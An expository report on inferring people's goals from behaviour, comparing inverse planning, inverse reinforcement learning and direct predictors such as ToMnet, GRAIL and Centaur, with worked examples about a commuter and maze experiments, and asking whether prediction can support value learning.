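# Inferring goals without representing them: can predicting behaviour support value learning?

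## The question and the ideas it needs

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do it all day with little effort, and psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each built formal versions of it. Machine learning researchers are interested in it because a machine that could infer people's goals from their behaviour could pursue those goals without anyone having to write them down first. Most goal inference methods contain a component that represents the goal. They may not need one, since a model can also learn to predict what people do next without such a component.

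Suppose two observers have watched a commuter walk to the same café every morning for a month. One has learned that she turns left at the corner, and the other has learned that she wants coffee and that the café is the nearest place to get it. On ordinary mornings both correctly predict a left turn, and another year of such mornings would not reveal a difference between their predictions. If scaffolding then blocks the café door, the first observer still predicts a left turn, but the second predicts a right turn towards a bakery that also sells coffee. Neither observer has ever seen her go there.

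The commuter may walk up to the scaffolding anyway, half asleep, because that is where she always walks. In that case the first observer predicts her behaviour better, so we can't conclude that the second observer understands more. We need to define some terms before we can say which observer does better, and at what.

### Agents, policies and rewards

A *state* is whatever in the situation bears on what happens next: where the commuter stands, what time it is, whether the café is open. An *action* is one of the moves available to her in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "at the corner, go left 98 times in 100" is one line of such a rule. A *reward function* gives a number for each step, higher when the step is better for the agent, and it is the usual formal stand-in for a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and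 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R(s, a, s′), since the number may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. They score a whole sequence of steps by the sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest expected sum.

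*Planning* means computing actions from a reward function, using a model of how the world responds. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to the commuter and each minute of walking subtracts 1. The café is three minutes away and the bakery six, so (ignoring γ) the café scores 7, the bakery 4, and going without coffee 0. A planner picks the café. If the café closes, a planner with the same reward function picks the bakery. A policy alone can't adapt this way, because it records what she does at the corner but not why. This is the main attraction of reward functions when a machine has to act in situations nobody has demonstrated.

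Agents themselves may or may not plan. In *model-based* learning, the agent learns how its environment works and plans with that knowledge. In *model-free* learning it keeps only a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought, and favours the actions with high estimates. Pearce, Fuchs and Keller (2022), in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, explain the difference with a coffee shop of their own: the daily stop on the way to work is probably model-free, while making coffee at home because the shop has closed for maintenance takes a model. The classic laboratory case is an experiment by Adams, which Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) recount in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. Rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness while the lever was out of reach. Moderately trained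 rats stopped pressing. Extensively trained rats carried on, as a model-free learner would, since no press of theirs had ever led to illness and the estimate for pressing was still high. (Habit and model-free learning are not quite the same thing. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning runs entirely on the value of outcomes, whereas a real habit persists whatever the outcome.)

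How an agent chooses is a separate question from how an observer predicts its choices. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without search, yet Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that "it wants to win" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights does. So a goal can be the best description of a system that never plans. People also expect others to act on a goal more often than they do, and underestimate habit. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route home from work, and then opened a shortcut. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the traveller would take the shortcut; of those who had seen eight, 86% did. Yet earlier research on virtual mazes, which Gershman and colleagues cite, suggests that after nine repetitions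 most people overlook half of the shortcuts that open up.

### Learning from what people do

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and computes a reward function that explains it. From a month of the commuter's walks, an IRL algorithm might compute that a coffee matters more to her than saving six minutes of walking. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. It gives algorithms for when the observer knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded paths. It also notes that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that has remained in the field ever since.

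Every IRL method needs an assumption, called the *behavioural model*, that links what a person wants to what she does. Assuming that she always picks the best option is a strong claim, and a milder and more popular model assumes that she mostly does. How accurate the inference needs to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that when engineers use IRL only to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as the imitation improves. The reward does need to match those intentions when engineers use IRL to find out what someone wants.

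*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy without a reward function. It uses supervised learning, which means learning from examples labelled with the right answer, in this case the action a demonstrator took. A program trained on the commuter's recorded walks outputs "left" at the corner because she went left there. A cloned policy is a kind of *direct predictor*, a model trained to output an agent's future behaviour from observations, with no goal component built in. In behaviour cloning, the machine also carries out the predicted actions itself.

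*Value learning* has a larger aim, which is for a machine to learn what people want well enough to act on it in new situations as well as familiar ones. A household assistant would achieve a small part of this if it had only seen the commuter at her usual café but could find her a coffee she liked in a foreign city. Nate Soares set out the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). He is concerned that a superintelligent machine will act as it was programmed to, which may not match what its makers intended, and so he considers machines that learn what to value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the problem that behaviour reveals only some of a person's values, which a machine must extend to situations where it hasn't observed the person. It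 proposes inferring values from other values as well as from actions. For example, if the commuter wants coffee because she wants to stay awake, the machine could infer that strong tea will probably do instead.

The best-known approach to value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from behaviour. Behaviour cloning can produce some of the same conduct without inferring a reward. Whether it can produce enough of that conduct to support value learning depends on what the inferred reward contributes to IRL, and therefore on what it means for a model to represent a goal.

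### What makes a goal explicit

In this report, a model represents a goal *explicitly* if it contains a *goal variable*, a part that stands for what the observed agent wants and that someone can read, change, and feed to a planner or predictor. This definition applies only to the observer's model, not to the commuter's mind.

Orseau and colleagues formalise the contrast. They describe a system either as a "device", a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", in terms of the function it optimises, and they compute which description better fits a given trajectory. In their experiments, a triangle moves about a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device is a table that takes the last move and the kind of cell straight ahead and returns the next move. With 24 input combinations and four possible moves for each, there are more than 10¹⁴ possible tables. There are only four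 agent descriptions, one for each balloon the triangle might be heading for. Having so few candidates is a large part of the benefit of a goal variable, but the observer must solve a planning problem for each one. Some systems are borderline cases. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat about equally easy to describe as "heats when the room is below the set temperature" and as "keeps the room near the set temperature".

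Discussions of explicit goals tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

A goal is *decodable* if someone can recover it from the model's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small second model trained for the purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based grid mazes to a goal square. Their probes recovered a coarse map from its activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves alone could mislead an observer about its goal. When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Someone who saw only the moves might well infer that the agent wanted keys. But decoding alone is also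 a weak test, because a probe can recover a goal that the model doesn't represent. In a town where the left turn leads only to the café, a probe could decode "café" from the first observer's model, which contains only "left".

A goal is *settable* if directly changing the variable that represents it changes the model's output in the way that a change of goal should. An *intervention* of this kind shows that the model uses the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) wrote new values along directions that probes had found in an agent's internal state. The agent then formed and carried out the plans that had been written in, which were worse than its own. A plan is more immediate than a goal, but the same test applies to goals, and it is striking that model-free training produced a plan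 that could be set in this way.

The most demanding property is *portability*, which means that someone can take the goal out of the situation where the observer learned it, give it to a planner in a new environment, and get sensible actions back. A goal can be settable without being portable. For example, a predictor might have an internal switch marked "café" and "gym" that selects one of two memorised routes. Flipping the switch changes the prediction correctly, but the switch is useless in any other town.

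Even a portable goal does not determine behaviour by itself, because the planner also needs a model of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) illustrate this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known outcome. They construct two causal models that the AI might hold, both of which match every observation of how patients respond in the original setting. If the patients then take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the expected outcomes of the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The AI's choice therefore depends on which model it holds, even though its goal is the same. In the café example, an observer who wants to predict what the commuter will do needs to know her beliefs as well as her goal, because she may never have heard of the bakery. A machine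 meant to help her should plan with the best facts available, whether or not she knows them.

The goal need not be a symbol, a word or an entry in a list. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a language model writing programs made up of several sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They located 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and added the heads' outputs together into one vector. Using the vector from three tokens (word fragments) before the code for a sub-task began, the model could describe that sub-task in ordinary words correctly about nine times in ten. When they transplanted the vector from a Python program into an unfinished C++ one, the model carried out the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time, by a generous standard that gave credit for partial implementations.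 So a learned vector that nobody had designed or labelled could be decoded, set and transferred, at least between programming languages. This was a favourable case because the same model produced and used the vector, the goal was the model's own next step, and the prompt had already stated each sub-task in words, whereas an observer watching a commuter has to infer a goal that nobody has stated.

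### Two claims to test

The proposal that a machine could learn what people want without representing their goals contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is that prediction without a goal variable is accurate enough. Both observers predict ordinary mornings correctly, so testing this requires cases like the blocked doors, where the situation has changed and the old regularity and the goal lead to different predictions. The baseline to beat is an observer that infers a goal from the same data. A direct predictor has no goal variable built in, but training may have put one there. If a network predicts the detour to the bakery and a decodable, settable goal is then found inside it, this shows that engineers don't need to design the variable, but not that prediction can work without one.

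The second claim is that such a predictor can yield a usable reward, meaning a function that a planner could maximise in a new setting with results the person would want. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this. A perfect predictor of the commuter also forecasts her lapses, so a machine that acted on its forecasts would lead her into the scaffolding on her sleepier mornings. A usable reward does not require perfect prediction either. An observer that knew only that she likes coffee and dislikes walking would get the timing of half her movements wrong, but could still find her the bakery.

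## Inferring a goal by inverting a planner

A planner takes a goal and computes actions from it. In inverse planning, an observer sees the actions and infers which goal would have led a planner to produce them. The observer who expected the commuter to turn towards the bakery could have learned her goal this way. Because the programmer builds in the goal variable, inverse planning is the natural standard for judging a direct predictor.

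### The calculation

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) reduce the method to a few lines in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, and a commuter on a straight street can illustrate them. The street has a café at its west end and a gym at its east end. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals, here A (the café) and B (the gym), and gives each a *prior*, its probability before the commuter moves. Knowing nothing about her, the observer gives each goal a prior of 0.50.

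The observer then runs a planner once for each goal. The planner computes Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. Chandra and colleagues do this by value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states reachable from it, until the values converge. Suppose each step takes a minute and each minute lowers the value by 1. If the commuter wants the café, a step west brings her a minute closer and a step east takes her a minute further away, so the step west is better by 2. If she wants the gym, the step west is worse by 2.

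Next, the observer turns these values into probabilities. Assuming that she always takes the best action would be risky, since a single absent-minded step east would then rule out the café for good. Most versions assume instead that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better actions are likelier but mistakes happen:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β·Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q_g(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in that state. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. With β = 1, she steps west with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if she is heading for the café, and 0.12 if she is heading for the gym.

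Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g)·P(g) / Σ_h P(a | s, h)·P(h)

Here h runs over the candidate goals. When the commuter steps west, the café gets 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 and the gym gets 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06. Dividing by their sum gives the café a probability of 0.88. This becomes the prior for the next step, and a second step west raises it to 0.98.

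Each step west multiplies the odds on the café by e^(2β), so a lower β makes every step weaker evidence. With β = 0.5, the first two steps raise the probability of the café to 0.73 and then 0.88. With β = 0.1, they raise it only to 0.55 and then 0.60, and she would have to take twenty steps west before the observer was 98% sure. At β = 0 she moves at random, so her steps carry no information about her goal. The prior also matters: if the observer had initially given the café a probability of only 0.10, because she usually trains at this hour, two steps at β = 1 would raise it to 0.86.

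To predict her next move, the observer averages the goals' predictions, weighting each by that goal's current probability. After one step west, the chance of a second step west is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. If scaffolding then closes part of the street, the observer reruns the planner on the new map and keeps the goal probabilities.

The hypotheses can include beliefs as well as goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) infers both in a treasure hunt where a player can take a small penalty to watch a better-informed player move. The model uses the inferred goal to decide whether to keep watching. On one map, the other player was heading for a chest that would reveal nothing useful, and people stopped watching after 3.9 steps on average, while the model stopped after 3. Across maps, the correlation between the model's watching times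 and people's was 0.83.

### Do people infer goals this way?

The founding study, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), compared this calculation with human judgement. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers paused each animation to ask where the alien was going. Some mazes had a solid wall across the direct route, and others had a wall with a gap.

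The gap shows what inverse planning adds to watching the direction of travel. When the wall is solid, every alien has to go round it, so the detour gives little evidence about which of the two goals beyond the wall the alien wants. If there is a gap, an alien heading for the lower goal would save time by going through it. People who saw an alien go round the wall despite the gap therefore rated the upper goal almost twice as likely as the lower one, even at moments when its latest moves fitted both equally well.

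Baker and colleagues tested three inverse planners, which differed in the kinds of goal the alien could have, and a simple rule that used only the last move. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight what the alien had wanted earlier, and in a third they predicted its route from a new starting point. The figures are correlations with people's answers.

| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
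|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule does nearly as well as the best planner. On most paths the latest move and the whole history point to the same goal, and the rule fails only on the few where they disagree. The third experiment separates the models much more clearly. An alien that had passed through the same empty square from several starting points probably wanted to visit that square, and people expected it to do so again from a new start. Only the model that allowed for stops on the way could represent this. Baker and colleagues had used the approach to predict behaviour under changed constraints in *Bayesian models of human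 action understanding* (2005).

Allowing richer goals risks overfitting, because a long enough list of stops can explain any path perfectly. The model therefore gives goals with stops a lower prior, so that a single small detour counts as noise but a repeated large one counts as intended. The opposite mistake is to treat intended behaviour as noise, which can happen when a model allows too few goals. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's answers best with β at 0.5, while the models with richer goals did best at 2 or above. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it fitted best when the alien's actions were assumed to be noisier. A value learner with too short a list of goals would similarly misclassify some of the things people want as errors.

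These correlations measure the method's agreement with human observers. The aliens had no goals apart from the paths that the experimenters drew, so the study is good evidence about how people interpret behaviour in mazes, but weaker evidence that the method correctly identifies what someone wants.

### Recognising a failed attempt

Boltzmann-rational agents plan perfectly but make random errors when they act. People often make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this limit on planning. Its agent draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine before it stops searching. It then follows its partial plan to a promising state and plans again from there.

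The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a collection of guesses about the agent. Each guess pairs a goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have made. After every move, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of the plan or departs from it. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

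One of their mazes contains three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It needed two other keys to reach the blue gem, so now it is stuck. SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that planned only a little way ahead would do this. An observer that assumed perfect planning would treat the same move as evidence against the blue gem, since a perfect planner would see that it makes the gem unreachable.

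Backtracking causes a similar problem. In another maze, an agent set off for the blue gem but had to turn back for a second key. When it turned back, people and SIPS both judged the blue gem more likely than before, but an inverse planner with Boltzmann noise kept favouring the yellow one, because Boltzmann noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its last moves. Over ten paths, SIPS correlated with human judgements at 0.89 and the Boltzmann planner at 0.51. The reason for the gap is clear enough, but its size is uncertain because only eight people took part.

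SIPS was less dominant at identifying the true goal. With three quarters of each path visible, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. A Boltzmann observer with unrealistic advance access to the paths reached 80%, while one without that access did no better than chance because its planner never finished computing the values. On paths recorded from five people, SIPS was right roughly three quarters of the time.

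The important change for value learning is that failing to reach a goal no longer counts as evidence against having it. Someone who runs for a train and misses it still wanted to catch it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines meant to act in people's interest will need to account for this, since people often fall short of their goals.

### Replacing the planner with learned policies

All that Bayes' rule takes from the planner is the probability of each action under each goal, and those probabilities could come from somewhere else. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, learn them from recordings. GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) trains one policy for each candidate goal on examples of an agent pursuing that goal. They try three training methods, the simplest of which is behaviour cloning. When a new, unfinished path comes in, GRAIL scores every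 policy by how closely its actions match the observed ones:

score(g) = −(1/T)·Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here π_g(sₜ) is the action that the policy for goal g outputs in state sₜ, aₜ is the action the agent took, and T is the number of observed steps. GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. It uses no prior and does not normalise the scores, so it returns a single goal without a degree of confidence.

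Learned policies are attractive because they capture habits. Elhadad and colleagues describe someone who has two equally quick routes to the grocery, one starting north and one starting east, and always goes north because that route passes a park. One morning this person walks east. An observer that assumes only efficient behaviour considers the grocery and the workplace equally likely destinations, but one that has learned the habit infers the workplace.

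They compared GRAIL with two recognisers that train a policy for each goal by reinforcement learning, one in a small grid world and one with a simulated robot arm. They measured performance by F1, which penalises both missed goals and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect recognition.

| Behaviour | How the experimenters produced it | F1 result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased but efficient | The agent always takes the same one of several equally short routes | GRAIL 1.0, rival 0.3 to 0.5 |
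| Suboptimal | Needless turns before every move in the grid | Gains of about 0.1 to 0.3 in most conditions |
| Noisy | Random disturbance of the robot arm's actions | Gains of up to 0.4 |
| Optimal | Shortest paths in the grid | About level; the rival leads with few goals, GRAIL with six |

The cloned policies' advantage over the rival is largest where behaviour departs from the ideal in a consistent way. With six possible goals, needless turns and 30% of the path visible, the cloned policies scored 0.84 and the rival 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the path visible, the rival was slightly ahead. The tests favoured imitation because the experimenters scripted the quirks and used the same ones in training and testing, and because neither rival used an inverse planner such as SIPS.

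GRAIL still has a goal variable, but each goal is only a label attached to a policy, much like the switch that selects one of two memorised routes. Elhadad and colleagues did not test transfer to new environments, and the label contains nothing a planner could use to choose actions there. For example, GRAIL can learn that someone walks past the park on the way to the grocery, but it cannot represent that the person likes parks. A machine would need that information to choose a route in another town.

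### Letting a language model supply the parts

Programmers have usually written the planner's model of the world by hand, which has limited inverse planning to mazes and toy puzzles. Several recent systems give some of this work to a language model and leave the inference to Bayes' rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) starts from a written description of a game show with trophies behind locked doors. A language model translates the description into planning code, and an inverse planner infers which trophy the contestant wants. NIPE matched human judgements better than a language model alone. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model for the planner's central task, estimating the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes work that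 also automates the choice of which mental variables to include.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, September 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of this division of labour. It studies what people infer when they read about situations such as two people buying one burrito and taking bites from it in turn. The pair may want the burrito very much, be close enough not to mind sharing saliva, or have no knife within reach. Each of these explanations makes the others less necessary to account for how they share it.

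A language model first lists other things the pair could have done, such as fetching a knife or leaving without eating. It then rates every option for how well it satisfies the desire, how much effort it takes, and how much it exposes the two people to each other. A fixed formula combines the ratings into a value:

U(a) = w₁·d·g(a) − w₂·effort(a) − w₃·risk(a)·(1 − I)ᵏ

Here d is how much the pair want the outcome, g(a) is how far action a delivers it, and I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues fitted the exponent k and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to people's answers. If k is 1 and sharing bites has a risk of 0.8, the last term before weighting is 0.8 for a pair with no intimacy and 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. The model uses the Boltzmann rule to turn the values into probabilities, then Bayes' rule to infer whichever quantity the reader has to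 judge.

In six experiments with 1,554 participants, this model reproduced the average shifts in people's beliefs with correlations of about 0.99. Sharing a burrito was stronger evidence of a craving when the two people were colleagues than when they were lovers, and weaker evidence of closeness when no knife was available. When the discomfort term was removed, the model's estimates of desire barely changed with the relationship, and a version with only that term could not estimate desire at all. Weights fitted to stories about food also predicted judgements about shared beds, borrowed phones and confided secrets, with a correlation of 0.977. This transfer is the most impressive result because it suggests that the formula captures something general about how people weigh such choices.

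The model fits people's judgements partly because Chen and colleagues examined its errors and then added a rule, which gives certain alternatives more weight when the observed action is surprising. They did not apply this rule to judgements of desire. They also tested only American readers and instructed the language model to answer as an ordinary American adult, but people elsewhere may see nothing risky in eating from the same dish. As with the aliens, the model is judged against what other people infer, because the characters in the stories have no desires to check against.

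### What the observer needs in advance

Each of these systems starts with a set of possible goals. The mazes had three, GRAIL's largest test had six, and the largest SIPS test had twenty. Chen and colleagues replaced the list with a scale of desire, but the story still specified what was desired. A missing goal is hard to notice because the probabilities sum to 1 whether or not the right answer is among them. Suppose the commuter is walking west to post a letter in a box next to the café. After two steps the observer is 98% sure that she wants coffee, and the probabilities give no sign of the error because someone who wanted coffee would take the same steps.

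Baker and colleagues also gave their models the effects and costs of every action, and assumed that participants already had similar knowledge. GRAIL with behaviour cloning does not need such a model of the environment, but without one it cannot plan when the environment changes.

The behavioural model is also an assumption, and if it is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong. For instance, all the versions described here assume that the agent is not performing for the observer. Chandra and colleagues exploit this assumption in animation by choosing moves for their effect on a simulated viewer. In one of their films, a robot seems to help a piece of cheese by pushing it to the tile the cheese seems to want, but then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. A person who knows that a machine is inferring their goals could mislead it in a similar way.

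The practical obstacle is often the time it takes to plan separately for every goal. In the maze of keys and gems, which has about 100,000 states, the ordinary Boltzmann observer spent 3,326 seconds preparing and still had no usable values. SIPS needed only 3.3 seconds because it plans only as far ahead as the agent's moves require, but it needed 375 seconds in a computer-security task with about 10³⁰ states. In the grid world, GRAIL's cloned policies trained in about 5 seconds per goal, compared with roughly 300 for the competing method. But GRAIL requires someone to first record an agent pursuing each candidate goal, knowing at the time which goal it is.

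## Predicting behaviour directly from observation

GRAIL's cloned policies replaced the planner, but someone still had to sort the recordings by goal. A direct predictor can train on unsorted recordings of many agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network whose design later work in this line builds on. It is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.

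### How ToMnet is built

ToMnet observes agents on an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, and the episode ends when it takes an object or runs out of time. ToMnet receives the layout of the whole grid and every move, but not the agent's reward function or any label that identifies the agent.

Three networks train together. The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes, turns each into a short vector of numbers, and adds the vectors up. The *mental state net* reads the current episode so far, along with the character vector, and produces a vector that summarises what is going on now. The *prediction net* takes both vectors and the current state of the grid. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of the squares the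 agent will occupy, with nearer moments weighted more heavily. For the commuter, the character vector would summarise a month of mornings, the mental state vector would summarise this morning's walk up to the corner, and the prediction net would output "left".

For the next action, the loss that training reduces is

L_action = −log π̂(aₜ | xₜ, e_char, e_mental)

Here π̂ is the predicted policy, aₜ is the action the agent took, xₜ is the state of the grid, and the two e's are the summaries. The loss is 0.11 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if it gave all five actions equal probability. Similar losses for the other outputs compare the predicted object with the one the agent took, and the predicted map with the squares it later visited. All the losses are weighted equally.

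Because ToMnet is trained on many agents, its weights encode what the agents have in common, and the character vector encodes what is particular to one agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the character vector to a posterior. ToMnet learns a shortcut from the observations to the prediction, whereas an inverse planner calculates its posterior.

### What it predicted

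The simplest agents had no goals. Each one chose its moves at random with its own fixed probabilities, and the experimenters controlled how unequal those probabilities tended to be. This makes the ideal prediction easy to calculate. After an agent has gone left once, the chance that it goes left again is 96% in the most predictable population and 25% in the most erratic one, only slightly above the one in five expected without that observation. ToMnet came close to the ideal predictions for whichever population it had trained on, and did worse on agents from a different one.

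The next agents planned perfectly to reach a preferred object, with a small penalty for each step. After seeing one past episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would head for in a new maze. It also learned when an agent's behaviour would not reflect its preference. If walls shut an agent in with only the blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the blue one even if it had previously chosen pink, because waiting would incur a larger penalty. In another version, a fifth of the agents had a much larger penalty per step and so tended to take the nearest object. If ToMnet had seen an agent make a long trip to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would seek orange from anywhere, but if it had seen the agent take a nearby green object, it predicted that the agent would again take something nearby. An inverse planner would conclude roughly the same by weighing penalties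 against rewards.

The hardest agents were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to visit a star and then a preferred object. Some were blind, some could see only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. On agents it had never seen, ToMnet without either summary had an average action loss of 1.12, equivalent to giving the agent's actual move a typical probability of 33%. With both summaries, the loss fell to 0.73, equivalent to a probability of 48%. Substituting another agent's character vector raised the loss to 1.69, which is worse than giving every move the same probability.

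To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes made the objects swap places when the agent reached the star. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction would miss a distant swap and walk back to where its object used to be. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the swap, but it still predicted that the agent would walk back. Psychologists use a similar test, the Sally-Anne test, to check whether children understand that someone else can be wrong about where an object is.

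ToMnet may not have represented the agent's belief, because a simpler rule of ignoring any change more than two squares away would give much the same prediction for the next move. ToMnet made the same predictions after training in mazes where nothing ever swapped, so it had no examples of agents misled by a swap. This result fits the simpler rule at least as well as it fits belief representation. The rule would need some refinement, though, because ToMnet used each agent's past behaviour to adjust its predictions when agents differed in how far they could see, and it predicted that agents would correct their course later on.

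### Where the goals came in

When an agent wants one object and usually gets it, a record of which object it took is nearly a label for its goal. So although ToMnet had no built-in goal variable, one of its training targets gave it information about goals. A later experiment provided information about beliefs in the same way, by training the agents to report where they thought each object was and then training ToMnet to predict those reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this version will scale, because an observer in the real world rarely has access to others' beliefs.

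Labels were not always necessary. For the perfect planners, the preferred object was easy to read off the character vector even when ToMnet had to predict only the next action. This was a favourable case because those agents differed in little except their preferred object, so the vector had little else to encode.

A model can also predict an agent's goal without having a goal variable that someone could edit to change the predicted actions. ToMnet's object prediction and action prediction branch off separately from the same internal layers, so overwriting "pink" with "blue" in the object prediction would leave the action prediction unchanged. Swapping in a different character vector, as the experimenters did, could change the predicted actions, but it would replace the agent's eyesight and habits along with its goal.

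More recent systems are often given the goals explicitly. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. One of its networks outputs the probability that the partner has each of several intentions, such as fetching an onion. The network learns from intention labels that the game environment provides, so it still needs a list of candidate goals, as an inverse planner does.

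### Judging a scene from positions and contact

An observer can also judge movements without predicting them. People seem to see at a glance whether two others are fighting or helping each other. SocialGNN, a model from 2023, computes such judgements from what is visible, without simulating anyone's plans.

Its main test used PHASE, a collection of 500 short animations in which two simulated creatures move around a walled space and push objects. SocialGNN turns every frame into a graph. Each creature or object is a node, with its position, velocity, angle and size, and an edge connects any two that are touching. For each edge, the model combines the features of the two nodes and the positions of the walls and landmarks. A recurrent network accumulates the results from frame to frame. After the last frame, a classifier outputs "friendly", "neutral" or "adversarial". The training labels are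 the answers most human viewers gave.

On held-out videos from the standard set, SocialGNN matched people's judgements better than SIMPLE, an inverse planner that simulates both the physics and the creatures' plans. SIMPLE did better on 100 further videos with new layouts and new goals, but it needed thousands of times as much computing power. SocialGNN's graph structure helped, since a similar network that received the same information as a flat list, including contacts, did worse.

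SocialGNN had an advantage in this comparison, since it trained on people's answers and SIMPLE did not. Each model also accounted for some of the variation in people's judgements that the other missed, which suggests that people combine quick perception with reasoning about goals. A drawback of SocialGNN's shortcut is that the model often mistakes competing creatures for collaborating ones, as *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found.

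### Language models trained on human choices

A language model is a direct predictor on a far larger scale. In its basic training it predicts the next token of a text, and its loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token, has the same form as ToMnet's action loss. Much text records what people did. If the text is a transcript of someone's choices in an experiment, the correspondence is nearly exact. The earlier choices are the past behaviour, the current question is the state, and the next token is the action. A video model that learns to predict how people in a scene will move is the same kind of predictor, but it predicts frames instead of tokens.

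*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts covered about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and only the tokens that recorded a choice counted towards the loss. The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. The figures are average losses per choice, so lower is better.

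| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

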